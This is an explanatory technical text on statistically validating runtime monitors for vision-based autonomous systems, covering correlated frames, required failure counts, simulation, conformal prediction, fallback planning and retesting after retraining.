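### Why successive video frames are not independent

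A camera that takes ten frames per second might miss a pedestrian in a dark coat for three seconds. That produces 30 failures, but they contain little more information than one. Suppose a test records 600 failed frames from 20 such encounters, and outcomes within an encounter have a correlation of 0.9. The formula for the effective number of networks works here too:

600 / (1 + 29 × 0.9) ≈ 22

A confidence interval based on 600 independent failures would be about five times too narrow.

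One solution is to score whole events. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat each simulated run as one sample and record the largest perception error in each region the run passes through. For a pedestrian monitor, developers could count each encounter once, and count it as caught only if the alarm came early enough for the vehicle to brake.

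Even separate encounters can share a cause, such as low sun or a dirty lens on one drive. Developers can allow for this by resampling whole drives when they calculate the interval. They also need to avoid splitting a drive between the tuning and test data, because near-copies of the same frame would then appear in both.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose developers want to show that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of the network's failures. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent failures would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

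*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So the test needs 59 independent failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the network fails on one frame in 10,000, collecting 59 failures takes about 590,000 independent frames on average. If the car meets an effectively new scene every ten seconds, that is more than 1,600 hours of driving. It would be about 16 hours if every frame of a ten-frame-per-second video were independent.

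Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 failures if the monitor misses none of them, 93 if it misses one, and 124 if it misses two. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 failures with no misses. Showing a rate below 5% separately for fog, night and rare objects takes 59 failures in each category, again with no misses.

A good monitor can also fail this test. If it truly catches 98% of failures, the chance that it catches all 59 is 0.98<sup>59</sup>, or about 30%. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how many failures to test and how many misses to allow. If they keep adjusting the threshold and retesting on the same failures until the monitor passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

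Labelling only the frames that a second network picks out as suspicious is less expensive than labelling all 590,000, but the measured coverage would probably be too high. This method finds the errors on which the two networks disagree and tends to leave out the errors they share, which a separate monitor is also more likely to miss.

### Simulation and fault injection

A simulator can produce thousands of failures with exact labels without injuring anyone. It can also run the whole system, as Terrosi and colleagues did with a simulated car in CARLA. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, also used CARLA to study automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11. They built a deliberately cautious model of the detector and used it to check the braking system as a whole.

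Testing in a simulator does not show whether the monitor catches real errors as easily as simulated ones. Geng and colleagues say it remains in question whether learned image generators can stand in for the real environment. The foundation-model tests described earlier give a reason for doubt, since one monitor detected artificial rain much more easily than real rain.

Developers can check whether the simulated failures are realistic by comparing the monitor's detection rate on them with its rate on a smaller number of real failures. If the monitor catches 90% of simulated fog errors but only 12 of 30 real ones, they should not use the simulated figure. Even if the two rates matched in fog, the simulator might still be unrealistic for overturned lorries.

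Fault injection means deliberately breaking something, for example by flipping bits in a shared backbone's weights, freezing the camera image or delaying the monitor's computation. It is the best way to check that an alarm reaches the brakes in time, and it can test a particular common cause directly. But it does not show how often such faults occur, and it does not cover cases where a healthy network overlooks a pedestrian. Both methods are better at disproving a claim than proving one. For example, a single injected fault that silences the monitor while the network keeps giving wrong answers disproves a claim that the two are protected from that fault.

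### What a safety proof needs from a monitor

Engineers often verify a complicated machine one part at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove what each part will do, given stated assumptions about the other parts. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for cameras called a perception contract, a limit on perception error tight enough to prove the whole system safe.

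A monitor can weaken the assumption. Instead of proving that the perception error always stays within some bound *b*, engineers prove two things:

- the planner keeps the car safe as long as the error is at most *b* whenever the monitor is silent;
- the fallback keeps the car safe after an alarm.

The remaining question is how often the error exceeds *b* while the monitor is silent. Coverage does not answer it. If *e* is the network's error rate, *c* the coverage and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

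*P*(error | silence) = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

With *e* = 1%, *c* = 40% and *f* = 5%, this is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.9405), or about 0.63%. Catching 40% of the errors therefore reduces the error rate among accepted frames only from 1% to 0.63%. If fog raises the network's error rate to 10% and the monitor performs as before, the error rate among accepted frames rises to 6.6%. A planner that was safe at 0.63% may not be safe at 6.6%, even though coverage has not changed.

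*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses this conditional probability to analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. The analysis replaces the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position, counting only images that passed a check. A program called a model checker then calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

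The check is a shared-feature monitor because it applies rules to values inside the network. It accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The network sorted the aircraft's heading into three classes with 69.99% accuracy on all images and 76% on the accepted ones. For position across the taxiway, accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78%. The published counts imply that the check rejected about 34% of the images with a wrong heading class and 11% of those with a right one. In the model, this modest improvement made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

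If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. In the model, every new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, so the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But images taken moments apart look much alike, so a view that fails once will probably fail again. The very low abort rate in the study depends partly on ignoring this similarity. Păsăreanu and colleagues also state that they assume a fixed distribution of images and independent, representative samples.

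Peper and colleagues show that a proven guarantee can fail when its assumptions stop holding. In one simulation, an agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. They used data from the original environment to prove that the agent would succeed at least 58% of the time, and it succeeded in every test there. When they added a constant offset to the estimates, the success rate fell below this bound, to between 50.5% and 2.5% depending on the size of the offset.

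Their remedy is to collect new runs and calculate how confident one can be that the old model still fits. This confidence was between 65% and 78% in the original environment and zero in all ten shifted ones. The test was fairly easy, though, because they left out smaller offsets they could not classify conclusively.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a proof of this kind with a way to set the alarm threshold. In model predictive control (MPC), a machine plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again.

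The planner always keeps two plans that begin with the same action. One continues the task. The other is a fallback that uses only sensors that do not depend on the perception network, and it ends in a recovery set, a group of states where the machine can stay safe without the network. When the monitor raises an alarm, the machine follows the latest fallback plan. For a delivery drone, the recovery set might be every landed position that is not on a road. In one simulation, the drone slowed before a road and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the other side.

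Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine stays within its safety limits if two plans exist at the start and the perception error stays within its bound until the alarm. The proof also assumes that the fallback sensors are accurate and that disturbances such as wind have a known limit.

The threshold is set by conformal prediction, which uses past scores to give a guarantee without assuming their distribution has a particular shape. The scores come from recorded runs in which a supervisor knows the machine's true position. Each run with a fault contributes one score, taken from the monitor at the first moment when the perception error exceeds the bound. Using one score per run avoids treating successive frames as independent.

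Suppose there are 99 such scores and the risk setting *δ* is 0.05. The monitor then raises an alarm on any score above the fifth lowest. In general, with *n* recorded faults,

*P*(no alarm in time | fault) ≤ *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the faults in service differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, the limit is 6% if TV is 0 and 26% if TV is 0.2.

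This formula limits the share of faults missed, so it sets a minimum for coverage. That is enough for the proof only because the proof allows for a fault in every run. Even if every run has a fault, 94% coverage guarantees that at least 94% of runs are safe, whereas 40% coverage would guarantee only 40%.

The method needs more than 19 failures for a 5% limit, compared with 59 in the joint test. But its guarantee is weaker, because it holds only on average over the calibration sets that developers might have collected. With 20 failures, the threshold is the lowest of the 20 scores, and the chance that the monitor's true miss rate is above 5% is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version that also limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set, but this version assumes that the scores are fully independent.

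Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran the aircraft at other times of day and in rain and snow. The monitor was a separate network, an autoencoder trained on the same images. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs. The miss rate stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs with an alarm, the aircraft would have failed without the fallback.

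Heavy weather changes the whole image, so these faults were probably easy for an autoencoder to detect. A poor monitor could meet the same guarantee, but it would raise many more false alarms. Suppose 10% of the network's faults occur on frames that the monitor's scores can't distinguish from ordinary ones, as could happen when the monitor shares the network's features. To miss only 5% of all faults, the monitor would have to catch half of these hidden faults, and so would raise an alarm on about half of ordinary frames.

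### When calibration data stop resembling deployment

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) relies on the same kind of assumption in its guarantee for a robot that switches to a fallback controller when it is likely to spill a bottle.

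Error limits can hold even when images differ from the perception network's training data. In a simulated driving task, Geng and colleagues gave blurred images to a network trained on sharp ones. They used conformal prediction to set a separate error limit for each region of the track, aiming for the limits to hold throughout 95% of runs. The limits held throughout 94.7% to 96.1% of 2,000 test runs, depending on the number of regions and how the researchers divided the permitted risk among them. The limits held because the calibration runs had the same blur and controller as the test runs.

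Calibration data depend on the controller used to collect them, because the controller determines what the camera sees. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a robot that collects calibration data with an ordinary controller and then uses the results to drive more cautiously. Others nearby react to the new behaviour, so the robot meets situations that its calibration data do not represent. Fallback-Safe MPC avoids this mismatch by collecting the data with its own planner, but changes in the weather or the streets can still make the data unrepresentative.

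The same problem affects the guarantee in Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues' *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). Their perception network outputs a set of possible positions for an aircraft on a taxiway, and a shield permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set. The calibration images come from a system without the shield, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies once the shield restricts the actions. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with the shield in place but leave the proof to future work.

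The simulation also shows a drawback of demanding more confidence. At 95% confidence, the shielded system completed more runs than one that trusted a single estimate. At higher levels, the sets often grew so large that no action was safe for every position in them, and the aircraft got stuck. The system then completed fewer runs, though it also failed less often.

In principle, developers can correct for a known change by giving more weight to calibration cases that are common in the new conditions. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this requires estimating how much more or less likely each input has become, which is difficult in practice for data as complex as images. *CoCoNav* (2026), which concerns robots moving through crowds, points out that guarantees for such systems also depend on the model of the robot's motion and on whether a safe fallback is available.

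### Testing again after retraining

As with the simulated car, coverage can change when developers retrain the primary network, even if the monitor stays the same. Retraining only the monitor doesn't change the network's errors, but it changes which ones the monitor catches. In either case, the old counts, conformal threshold and value of *P*(error | silence) apply only to the previous pair of components.

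Rerunning both components on stored frames is an easy first step, but developers have to keep the frames that the old network got right. Suppose the old network failed on 59 frames, and retraining fixes 40 of those but causes 30 new failures on frames the old network got right. The new network then has 49 failures, and a library of old failures contains only 19 of them. Stored frames also become less useful as developers reuse them to choose between versions. If the new network makes the car drive differently, the car will encounter scenes missing from the old recordings, so the test also needs new drives.

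Some systems keep learning while they run, so there is no fixed version to test. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies monitors that share their scores with a forecasting model of this kind. Dependence in the model's errors can carry over to the scores, and adaptation can strengthen it, which undermines the exchangeability that the monitor's guarantee requires. For a perception system, the simplest solution is to collect data on the road but install updates only as fixed versions, each with its own joint test.
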